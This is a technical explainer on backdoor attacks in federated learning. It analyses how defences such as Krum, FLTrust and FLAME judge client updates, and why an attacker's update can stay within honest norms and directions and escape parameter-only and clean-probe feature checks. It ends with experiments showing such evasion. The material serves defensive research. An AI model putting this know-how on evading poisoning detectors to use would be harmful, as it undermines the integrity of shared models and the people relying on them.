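# Federated backdoors: when parameter-only filtering misses them, and whether adding feature-space evidence helps

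## How a backdoor enters a federated model and what the server can inspect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server merges the changes into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the most useful data, typed messages and personal photos, are also what people least want to upload. Google and the Chinese bank WeBank have since used the method, Google for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard and WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

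The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that a client trained honestly. A malicious client can use its contribution to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The server's main chance to catch this is in the short time between receiving the clients' contributions and merging them.

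### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first sends the current global model, with weights $w^t$, to a selection of clients. In the "cross-device" setting, these can be a small fraction of all clients, such as ten thousand phones out of ten million (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*). In the "cross-silo" setting, the clients are a handful of organisations, and the same ones can take part in every round.

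Each selected client $i$ then trains its copy on its own $n_i$ examples, often passing over them several times, and arrives at new weights $w_i$. The difference $\delta_i = w_i - w^t$ is the client's update. Finally the server adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\delta_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Many defence papers drop the weights $n_i/n$ and count every client equally, since a malicious client can overstate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

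Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. The server's broadcast at the start of every round gives the clients that common starting point.

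Averaging has a weakness that comes from its arithmetic. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines the clients' vectors linearly, with fixed non-zero weights, a single client who knows the other vectors can force the result to be any vector whatever. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.)

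### The attacker's two aims

An attacker who only wanted to ruin the model could send noise, and the server would notice the damage by testing accuracy. A backdoor attacker wants the model to stay good. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, write the two aims as a pair of inequalities. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, a trigger $\tau$ and a target label $y^*$,

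$$\Pr[f(x)=y] \ge 1-\epsilon_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \Pr[f(x+\tau)=y^*] \ge 1-\epsilon_{\text{attack}},$$

with both $\epsilon$ terms far below 1. The first probability is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The second is the attack success rate, or ASR.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which triggered inputs are counted. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts only those whose true label differs from the target. If inputs from the target class were also counted, a perfect model with no backdoor would show an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because it would correctly give the target label to a tenth of the images. Excluding those images reduces its ASR to zero.

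Some triggers are patches of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concentrated on "semantic" triggers, features that already occur in ordinary inputs, such as a racing stripe on a car, so nobody has to alter the image when the model is in use. It also showed that one malicious participant, selected in one round, could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker needed to control only 8 of them to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 for an attacker who tampered only with training data.

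### The usual threat model

In most of the literature, the attacker fully controls some clients and nothing else in the system. On those clients, the attacker can choose the training data, set the learning rate and number of passes, edit the weights before sending them, and change tactics between rounds. The honest clients and the server follow the protocol. The server also runs any defence, but it cannot access the clients' private data.

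Papers usually assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Many defences rely on this assumption because they take the majority as their standard of normal behaviour. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. Its server judges clients against a small clean dataset of its own, and its convergence theorem holds for any number of malicious clients, under assumptions that include honest clients' data coming from the same distribution as the server's.

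There is less agreement about what the attacker knows. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the server's operations, including the defence. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker see the global model but no other client's local model. Cao and colleagues, in their hardest setting, give the attacker everything, including the honest clients' data and updates. An ASR measured under one of these assumptions does not carry over to another.

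### What the server can compute

In an invented round with five clients, only two of the model's many weights change. Clients A, B and C are honest and hold typical data. D is honest but holds unusual data. E is malicious and uses a crude attack. The server has one clean probe image and can run each client's model on it. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real attacks.

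| Client | Update | Norm | Distance from A | Cosine with A | Activations on the probe image | Activation distance from A | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0 | 1.00 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.94 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| C | (4, 4) | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0.99 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| D | (0, 5) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
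| E | (12, −5) | 13.0 | 12.7 | 0.25 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The columns from the norm to the cosine are parameter-space evidence, which the server computes from the updates alone. The norm $\|\delta_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_{i,k}^2}$ is the length of an update. The Euclidean distance $\|\delta_i-\delta_j\|$ measures how far apart two updates end. The cosine,

$$\cos(\delta_i,\delta_j)=\frac{\delta_i\cdot\delta_j}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|\delta_j\|},$$

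compares direction and ignores length: it is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Multiply E's update by a hundred and its cosines stay as they are.

The server has to run the models to fill in the remaining columns. It adds $\delta_i$ to the global weights to recover client $i$'s model, feeds in the probe image and records the activations of the penultimate layer. These are the last internal values before the model produces its output, and people often treat them as the model's summary of the input. Distances between activations are feature-space evidence. The final column is the model's output.

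E classifies the probe image correctly and confidently, as expected of a backdoored model when the image carries no trigger. Its third activation is out of line with the other models'. But D's activations lie almost as far from A's as E's do, even though D is benign. On this one image, the parameter columns separate D from E much better than the feature columns do. That result depends on the numbers chosen for this example, and other numbers would reverse it.

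Real defences use more probe data than one image, though often not much more. Obioma and colleagues use 64 samples. *When Does Trust Help?*, a 2026 evaluation of defences for network-intrusion detectors, sets aside at least 1,024. In that evaluation, the server scores each client's model using its penultimate-layer features and its logits (the raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities). If there are $N$ clients and the server allows for $f$ attackers, it keeps the $N-2f$ models with the highest scores. With the five clients above and $f=1$, it would keep three.

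### Filtering, down-weighting and clipping

Once the server has its measurements, it can filter out suspect updates, down-weight them so they count for less in the average, or clip updates. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit without changing its direction. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied norm clipping as an early defence against backdoors in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. Three well-known methods that judge clients by parameter-space evidence alone show how these operations work.

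**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one update and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each client by summing the squared distances from its update to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, then selects the client with the lowest score. The method requires $2f+2<n$, so five clients allow for one attacker, and each score covers two neighbours. In the invented round, Krum picks C, which scores 2, while A and B score 3, D scores 27 and E scores 273.

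Krum's proof depends on more than the number of clients and attackers. It also assumes that honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution, and that their scatter is small compared with the length of the true gradient, the direction of steepest change in the training loss. For five clients and one attacker, the scatter must stay below about a quarter of that length. If we take the honest average in the example as the true gradient, its length is 4.9, so the limit is about 1.1. The honest updates scatter by about 1.8, mostly because of D, which exceeds the limit. Krum chose an honest client here, but the theorem did not guarantee a safe choice. Even where the theorem applies, it only covers whether training converges, and a model with a backdoor can still converge.

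**FLTrust**, from Cao and colleagues, down-weights. The server collects a small clean "root" dataset, around 100 examples, by paying people to label images, say, or by having employees type. Each round it trains its own copy of the global model on these data and obtains a reference update $\delta_0$. A client's trust score is its cosine with the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$TS_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(\delta_i,\delta_0)\bigr), \qquad \delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|\delta_0\|}{\|\delta_i\|}\,\delta_i .$$

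The fraction $\|\delta_0\|/\|\delta_i\|$ rescales every update to the length of the reference. If the reference in the invented round is (3, 3), the scores for A to E are 0.99, 0.99, 1.00, 0.71 and 0.38. E's share of the average falls from 20% to about 9%, and its length falls from 13 to 4.2. Together, these changes reduce the size of E's contribution from 2.6 to 0.4 but don't eliminate it. D also loses some of its share because its data is unusual.

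FLTrust is a parameter-only method, even though it needs data on the server, called the root set. The server trains its own model on the root set and compares the resulting update with the clients' updates. It never runs a client's model on those data, so it collects no feature-space evidence. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) still uses the same formulas, with a root set of 1,000 images.

**FLAME**, from Nguyen and colleagues, filters, clips and then adds noise. It computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between every pair of clients, then uses the HDBSCAN algorithm to group clients by density and mark the rest as outliers. A group must contain more than half the clients, which means at least three of the five in the example, and the server drops every client outside the group. A, B and C are within 0.04 of one another. E looks like the outlier because its nearest neighbour is 0.49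 away. D is 0.20 from A, and whether it stays depends on the density level HDBSCAN selects.

FLAME then clips each update that passed the filter to the median norm of all the updates, which is 5 here. If E had passed, clipping would have cut its length from 13 to 5. The server then adds random noise to the new global model, in proportion to the clipping limit, to remove any remaining backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues say that no filter can find every backdoored model, because the attacker controls both angle and length. They built the clustering step to remove the updates with the most impact. Their proof that large angles and lengths make a backdoor harder to remove with noise covers only linear models, and for deep networks they rely on experiments.

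None of the three methods uses the last three columns of the table. Obioma and colleagues consider this a basic defect because they think a backdoor can show up in a model's representations even when its parameters look ordinary.

### Honest clients with unusual data

Clients in federated learning are normally in D's position in the example. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are in effect random draws from one common pool. The data on one person's phone or in one hospital's records are far from a random draw. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) sorts the departures from IID that matter here into three kinds.

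- **Label skew**: clients hold the classes in different proportions, as when one hospital specialises in a few diseases. Experimenters simulate it by giving each client a fixed number of classes, or by dividing each class among the clients according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard recipe for random proportions. Its parameter $\beta$ controls the imbalance, and a smaller $\beta$ means a more lopsided split.
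- **Feature skew**: the same classes look different from client to client. People write the digit 7 in different ways. Experimenters divide handwriting by writer, or add a different amount of noise to each client's images.
- **Quantity skew**: some clients simply have far more data than others.

When data are skewed across clients, even honest clients' models diverge, because each model fits its own client's data and can end up far from what suits everyone. In Li and colleagues' tests with no attacker, label skew reduced accuracy the most, especially when each client held a single class, while feature skew and quantity skew had little effect.

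Skew that has little effect on accuracy may still affect a filter. A client with more data takes more training steps per pass, which tends to produce a longer update, so quantity skew can spread out the honest norms that a clipping rule depends on. Label skew spreads out the directions of honest updates, as with D. Skew can also affect feature-space evidence, since a model trained on one kind of image may represent the server's probe images differently. Lyu and colleagues plotted both kinds of evidence for a simple pixel-patch attack. Under label skew, the honest updates spread toward the malicious ones and the gaps between honest and malicious activations narrowed, though the activations in general remained separable.

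Test results therefore depend on the type of skew used. Lyu and colleagues divide label skew into three variants, giving five types of non-IID data in all. They list eleven earlier defences, including FLTrust and FLAME, none of which was originally evaluated on more than two of the five types.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Everything above assumes that the server can look at each client's update. Many designers of federated systems have worked to prevent this because updates leak private data. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in a simple word-prediction model, certain weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user recently typed.

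Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks like random numbers to the server, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, leaving the true sum. The protocol also handles phones that drop out midway. The extra communication is manageable. With 1,024 users and about a million weights, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without the protocol.

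In the invented round, the server would receive the sum (23, 11) and could work out the average, (4.6, 2.2). It could not compute any entry in the table, because the norms and cosines require individual updates and the activations require individual models, which the server can rebuild only from those updates. It could still run the merged global model on its probe image, but an odd activation would not be enough to identify which client to exclude. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation makes backdoor attacks easier, since the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender.

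Defence papers mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the server can read each update. Some work tries to keep updates private while still checking them for backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that runs under secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other attempts. PEAR computes similarity scores on encrypted updates, and FedGT borrows from group testing, which screens pooled samples to find the few infected ones. These approaches mainly preserve parameter-space evidence. For feature-space evidence, Obioma and colleagues suggest extracting the activations inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read,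 although their own implementation does not use one.

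## Theory: why an ordinary-looking update can carry a backdoor

Critics of parameter-only filtering argue that the server should also run each client's model on some data and examine its internal activations. In *FLARE*, a defence first published in 2022, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported that a poisoned model's weights can be very close to those of honest models while its penultimate-layer activations diverge. Lyu and colleagues built their 2025 defence, GeminiGuard, on the claim that weights and activations give complementary evidence. Obioma and colleagues take a similar view in FeRA, also from 2025.

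The argument has four premises:

1. Parameter-only filters use the size and direction of an update.
2. An attacker can keep both ordinary and still plant a backdoor.
3. A working backdoor must change the model's internal representations.
4. The change will show when the server runs the client's model on its probe data.

The claims about size and direction are well supported. The claim about probe data is weaker, because probe data normally contain no trigger, and a backdoor need not change anything on inputs without one.

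### What size and direction leave open

*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) lists 24 similarity-based defences, all of which use the norm, the Euclidean distance or the cosine. Seventeen use the cosine. The list includes FLARE, which measures distances between activations, so not every defence on it is parameter-only. None of the eleven earlier defences that Lyu and colleagues compared analyses both weights and activations. Eight analyse weights, two analyse activations, and one analyses neither.

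These surveys describe common practice, not everything a server could measure. Besides an update's size and direction, a server could examine its singular values, individual layers and individual coordinates.

The three usual measurements overlap more than they seem to. For an update $a$ and a reference $r$,

$$\|a-r\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|r\|^2-2\,\|a\|\,\|r\|\cos(a,r),$$

so a server that knows both norms and the cosine already knows the distance. In two dimensions, only two vectors share a given norm and a given cosine with the reference, and they are mirror images. In three dimensions there is a whole circle of them. With a million weights, they form a sphere of 999,998 dimensions, and every point on it gets the same three measurements. Comparing an update with nine other clients instead of one reference adds at most eight more constraints, which is very little against a million.

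Distances also become less informative as models grow, as *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes. If two updates differ by 0.001 in each of a million weights, the distance between them is $\sqrt{10^6\times 0.001^2}=1$. Two updates that differ by 1 in a single weight and match everywhere else are also at distance 1. Honest clients normally differ a little in every weight, so the server has to tolerate distances of this size, and an attacker can concentrate the same distance in a few weights that matter. For a fixed difference per weight, the distance the server must tolerate grows with the square root of the number of weights.

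### How small a backdoor can be

This tolerance can do harm because a backdoor often doesn't need a large change to the model. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proved this with a theorem that connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model give the wrong answer.

Take one layer of a fully connected network, with weight matrix $W$. Feed in a set of clean inputs and $m$ backdoor inputs, and record the activations that enter the layer, one row per input. Let $\rho$ be the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. This number is close to zero when some row is nearly a combination of the others. If altering each backdoor input by less than $\varepsilon$ would already produce the attacker's label, then there is a new weight matrix $W'$ that plants the backdoor and satisfies

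$$\|W-W'\|\le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, four backdoor inputs and $\rho=0.5$, the change is at most 0.4.

The proof solves a system of linear equations for a change in weights that leaves the layer's output unchanged on every clean input and shifts it on every backdoor input by as much as the adversarial alteration would have. If the rows of activations are linearly independent, a solution exists, and the smallest one satisfies the bound. Later layers then receive the same values as before on the clean inputs, so their activations don't change either.

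The theorem's independence condition requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are inputs. A layer of 128 units can meet it for 64 probe images and a few backdoor inputs, but not for a training set of 50,000 images. The theorem proves only that such a change exists, and an attacker who has never seen the server's probe images would have trouble finding one that fits them exactly.

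A small change also barely alters the update's direction. If an attacker adds a change of length 0.2 at right angles to an honest update of length 1, the cosine between the result and the honest update is $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or about 0.98. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that any outlier filter that accepts at least one update will accept backdoor updates that deviate little enough from the honest average. But a deviation that small may not leave a lasting backdoor, especially after the server averages it with honest updates.

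### From a change in weights to a change in features

Let $h(x;w)$ be the features, or activations, that a model with weights $w$ produces on input $x$. When a client's update $\delta$ is small, the resulting change in features is approximately

$$h(x;\,w^t+\delta)-h(x;\,w^t)\;\approx\;J(x)\,\delta .$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table with one row per feature and one column per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which a feature changes as a weight changes, at input $x$. Because the Jacobian depends on $x$, the same update can barely affect the features of one input and strongly affect those of another, and a backdoor uses this difference. The approximation becomes less accurate as updates get larger, for example when clients train for many passes between rounds.

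The simplest case is a linear model whose output is a single score, $w\cdot x$. The Jacobian of the score with respect to the weights is then the input $x$, and the relation is exact. Let $b$ and $u$ be perpendicular unit vectors. Clean inputs have no component along $u$, and the trigger adds 10 units in that direction. An honest client sends the weight update $b$, and a malicious client sends $0.98\,b+0.2\,u$.

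| | Honest update | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Component along $b$ | 1 | 0.98 |
| Component along $u$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Norm | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine with the honest update | 1 | 0.98 |
| Score change on a clean input with 3 units along $b$ | 3 | 2.94 |
| Score change on the same input with the trigger | 3 | 4.94 |

The malicious update has the same length as the honest one and almost the same direction. For comparison, honest clients A and B in the earlier five-client example had a cosine of 0.96. Yet under the malicious update, the trigger raises the score by $0.2\times10=2$. If 2 of 10 clients are malicious and the server averages all ten updates equally, the trigger's effect grows by $2\times2/10=0.4$ per round. If nothing erodes it, the effect reaches 8 after 20 rounds. An input that scores −5 without the trigger would then score +3 with it.

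The component along $u$ has no effect on clean inputs. The only difference in the table, 3 versus 2.94, arises because both updates have length 1. Ordinary variation between clients would hide this difference.

Assuming no erosion is reasonable in this model. The gradient of a linear model's loss on any example is a multiple of the example's input, so honest clients with clean data never change the weights along $u$. They would weaken the backdoor only if they held triggered inputs with correct labels, or if their training steadily shrank all weights. In a deep network, the same weights serve many inputs, so honest training can disturb a backdoor, and the total after 20 rounds would normally be below the simple sum.

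Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general result about backdoors in classifiers trained on one central dataset. In their linear case, the clean inputs occupy only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions, and the trigger is at right angles to all of them. If the attacker adds enough triggered examples with the wrong label, training will with high probability produce a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs and wrong on triggered ones. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how much clean data there is, so their share of the dataset can shrink toward zero as the clean data grows.

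When $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions the clean data use. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has about a tenth of its length inside any given 100-dimensional subspace. That overlap does little harm if clean inputs lie far enough from the decision boundary.

Manoj and Blum also proved that no backdoor can meet their success conditions if the model class has zero memorization capacity for the triggers available to the attacker. They define this capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the class can label arbitrarily while still labeling real data correctly. It is at least $d-s$ for the linear classifiers above, but zero for a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin when real data is spread over the whole input space. In that case, any change to the weights would also change some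 answers on ordinary inputs, and clean test data could reveal it.

### Whether a backdoor must change the representations

The FLARE paper supports this premise with two propositions about the last layer of a classifier. The layer holds a weight vector for each class, and the model picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the input's features. In the first proposition, Wang and colleagues rewrite this rule in terms of distance, so that each class vector serves as a template and the model picks the template nearest to the features, after a correction for the templates' lengths. For a backdoor to work, the features of a triggered input must therefore be nearer to the target class's template than to any other, after the same correction.

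The second proposition limits how far the output can move when the features move. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two feature vectors, $q_1$ and $q_2$ the class probabilities they produce, and $\Omega$ the last layer's weights, then

$$\|q_1-q_2\|\le\|\Omega\|\,\|r_1-r_2\| .$$

Suppose a trigger moves a model from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. The distance between the two probability vectors is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. If $\|\Omega\|=2$, the features must differ by at least 0.71.

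The inequality requires both feature vectors to pass through the same last layer. Wang and colleagues argue that this is nearly true in federated learning, because all clients start from the same global model and train only briefly. But it need not hold for a malicious client, who can change the last layer. The linear example is an extreme case because, if we treat its inputs as the features, the malicious update changes only how the model turns features into a score. A server that compared penultimate activations would find no difference, even on a triggered input, so it would also have to compare the outputs.

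If outputs are included, the premise is true almost by definition, because a working backdoor changes the answer on triggered inputs. But the inequality guarantees a change in features only on triggered inputs, not on clean ones. The converse doesn't hold, because features can shift a good deal without changing any label, as they do for an honest client with unusual data.

### What probe data without a trigger can show

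Servers seldom have triggered inputs to test with. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a typical setting in which the server has a small labelled set of trigger-free inputs and knows neither the trigger nor the target label. In the linear example, testing on these inputs cannot reveal the backdoor, however many there are, because no trigger-free input has a component along $u$.

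Counting dimensions suggests how much freedom an attacker has in a deep network. FLARE uses ten probe images and 128 penultimate features, so the server records 1,280 numbers for each client. To first order, keeping these numbers fixed imposes 1,280 linear conditions on the update. In a model with a million weights, at least 998,720 independent directions satisfy them all. Most of those directions may be useless for a backdoor. The attacker needs one that also changes the response to triggered inputs, and to first order one exists unless the Jacobian rows for those inputs are linear combinations of the rows for the probe images. Using more probe images, and more varied ones, constrains the update further and leaves the attacker fewer directions.

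There is also reason to expect a clean probe to work in practice, because attackers usually train a backdoor into a model, and training on a triggered image also changes the response to the image's ordinary content. In the linear model, one gradient step on a triggered input adds a multiple of that input to the weights. If the ordinary part has length 3 and the trigger has length 10, the step moves the triggered score in proportion to $3^2+10^2=109$ and the clean score in proportion to $3^2=9$, so the clean score moves about 8% as much as the triggered score.

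The attacker has an incentive to undo this spillover because it can reduce clean accuracy. But accuracy depends only on the final label, so the attacker can keep every clean label correct and still leave the activations shifted. The server could detect this shift if the attacker hasn't also tried to keep the activations ordinary. In FLARE's own tests, which used ten clean probe images from one class, malicious models' activations were distinguishable from those of honest models.

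Obioma and colleagues plotted a case where malicious and honest clients separate much less clearly. They reduced the changes that each client's update made to the model's representations to two dimensions, and the malicious clients lay among the honest ones. Similarity scores between representations also overlapped. The clients may still be separable, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a gap that exists in other dimensions. Obioma and colleagues use the plot to argue against relying on a single feature measurement, and they propose measuring several properties of the representations together. They argue that a backdoor cannot stay effective, keep an ordinary size and avoid their variance tests all at once, but they are generalising from the attacks they observed. In the linear example, an effective update of ordinary size produces almost the same responses to clean inputs as an honest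 one, so no statistic of those responses would reliably expose it.

A server could search for inputs on which the model misbehaves instead of relying on a fixed probe. *Attack of the Tails*, by Wang and colleagues, gives two reasons why this search can fail. Deciding whether a network with ReLU units agrees with a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. An attacker can also confine the backdoor to a region so small that random inputs almost never land there and gradients do not indicate where it is. For example, if inputs have 50 coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the backdoor responds only when all 50 exceed one half, the chance that any of 64 random probes triggers it is below one in ten trillion. These are worst-case results and do not imply that the backdoors in typical experiments are this hard to find.

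Cryptography gives a stronger limit on detection. Under standard assumptions, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the result to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Their attacker publishes a complete model and hides the backdoor under random noise in the weights. A federated server also has the weights each client started from, and neither proof covers what it could detect by comparing the client's update with honest ones, which don't look like pure noise.

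Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, installing the rule amounts to learning it. A defender with as many labelled examples of the rule as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule. This limit on attackers offers a federated server little help, because the server has no such examples and a malicious client can edit weights directly. The theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

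### Features as a function of the parameters

Lyu and colleagues treat weights and activations as two perspectives on a client. Both come from the same update. The server knows the global weights $w^t$ and chooses the probe inputs $X$ itself, so the features it records for client $i$ are

$$h_i=h(X;\,w^t+\delta_i).$$

This formula depends on the client only through $\delta_i$. Two clients that send identical updates produce identical activations, even if one is honest and the other malicious. Running the model therefore cannot reveal anything about the client that isn't already in the update.

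Running the model adds knowledge of the task. The probe inputs are examples of real data, and the update alone doesn't tell the server what real data look like. The forward pass, the calculation that takes an input through the network, then condenses a million weights into a summary of how the model behaves on those examples. The first-order relation shows how this summary differs from a plain distance. For clients $i$ and $j$, with $J$ now covering all the probe inputs,

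$$\|h_i-h_j\|^2\approx(\delta_i-\delta_j)^{\top}J^{\top}J\,(\delta_i-\delta_j).$$

The Euclidean distance between two updates weights every direction equally, while the feature distance between them weights each direction by how much it changes the model's features on the probe inputs.

This reweighting can remove differences that don't matter. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. If a client doubles the bias and all the weights going into the unit and halves all the weights coming out, the network computes the same function. The Euclidean distance between the old and new parameters is not zero, but the final activations are unchanged as long as the unit is in an earlier layer.

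The same reweighting can remove the evidence of a backdoor. In the linear example, a probe of clean inputs gives the direction $u$ a weight of zero. The updates still contain the evidence, because the two malicious clients have a component of 0.2 along $u$ and the eight honest clients have none. Given $u$, the server could separate the two groups perfectly using that component alone. The norm and cosine combine it with all the other components, and the clean probe discards it. A probe input with even a small component along $u$ would restore the evidence in proportion to the size of that input component.

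### Combining two imperfect detectors

Detectors that use different summaries of the same update can make different mistakes, which is the practical reason to use both. As an invented example, suppose a parameter detector flags 80% of malicious updates, a feature detector flags 70%, and each wrongly flags 10% of honest updates.

If the errors are independent and the server excludes a client when either detector flags it, the rates for malicious and honest clients are

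$$1-(0.2\times0.3)=0.94,\qquad 1-(0.9\times0.9)=0.19 .$$

If the server requires both flags, they are

$$0.8\times0.7=0.56,\qquad 0.1\times0.1=0.01 .$$

The table applies these rates to the ten clients of the linear example, eight honest and two malicious. The last column assumes the server still divides by ten after excluding clients, so each malicious update it accepts adds 0.2 to the score on triggered inputs.

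| Rule | Malicious updates flagged | Honest updates flagged | Honest clients excluded per round, of 8 | Malicious updates accepted per round, of 2 | Trigger's effect after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Parameter detector only | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Feature detector only | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Either flag | 0.94 | 0.19 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
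| Both flags | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 3.5 |

Excluding a client when either detector flags it nearly stops the backdoor, but also excludes about one and a half honest clients per round. Requiring both flags excludes only one honest client in about twelve rounds, but lets through more than twice as many malicious updates as the parameter detector alone. Combining the evidence can therefore make a defence stricter or more lenient than either detector alone. GeminiGuard is closer to the stricter rule because it filters updates by their weights and then down-weights the remaining ones based on their activations, whereas one of FeRA's two filters requires several signs together, like the more lenient rule.

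The independence assumption is generous. If the errors on malicious updates have correlation $c$, the probability that both detectors miss the same update is

$$0.2\times0.3+c\sqrt{0.2\times0.8\times0.3\times0.7}\;\approx\;0.06+0.18\,c .$$

At $c=0.5$ this is 0.15, so the either-flag rule catches 85% of malicious updates instead of 94%. Its advantage over the parameter detector alone shrinks from 14 percentage points to 5. If every update that passes the parameter detector also passes the feature detector, the advantage disappears.

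Correlated false alarms also change how many honest clients each rule excludes. At the same correlation of 0.5, requiring both flags excludes 0.44 per round, up from 0.08, while the either-flag rule excludes 1.16, down from 1.52.

The parameter and feature checks are likely to make correlated errors. To first order, the feature distance between two clients is at most the norm of the Jacobian times the distance between their updates. An update very close to the honest ones in weights will therefore also be close in features, unless it moves in a direction to which the probe inputs are unusually sensitive. Honest clients with unusual data can trigger both alarms for the same reason. In the five-client example, client D was far from A in both its update and its activations.

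The feature detector may also be useless against a particular attack. Suppose it flags malicious updates at the same 10% rate as honest ones, as it would if the backdoor left no trace on the probe. The either-flag rule then catches 82% of malicious updates, only 2 points more than the parameter detector alone, and still excludes 19% of honest updates instead of 10%. Requiring both flags would catch 8% of malicious updates.

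These averages also treat each round as an independent draw. A client's data change slowly, so in a cross-silo system a strict rule could exclude the same one or two honest clients in most rounds, and the shared model would learn little from their data.

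## Experiments in which parameter-only filters miss backdoors

In experiments, parameter-only filters have missed backdoors when the attacker keeps updates within the range of honest ones, the backdoor changes only a few layers, honest clients differ widely, training is nearly finished, or most clients hold a small amount of poisoned data. Feature-space evidence would help in some of these cases but not in others.

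### Updates kept within honest bounds

In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured how much malicious and honest updates overlapped among 20 clients, four of which ran 3DFed. This 2023 attack keeps several properties of its updates ordinary at the same time and adjusts them according to whether the server accepted earlier updates. The malicious updates had norms no larger than those of the honest ones. When the researchers reduced all the updates to two dimensions, the malicious ones lay among the honest ones.

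The cosines overlapped too. A malicious and an honest update had a cosine of about −0.08, and so did two malicious updates. Cosines between honest updates ranged from −0.54 to 0.77.

Two opposite rules would fail here. A filter that removes updates pointing away from the others would first remove the honest pair with a cosine of −0.54. FoolsGold, a defence that penalises clients for sending updates that are too alike because it assumes that attackers with a shared goal will send similar ones, would first penalise the honest pair at 0.77. The malicious clients' cosines fall in the middle of the honest range, so no cutoff on pairwise cosine can isolate them.

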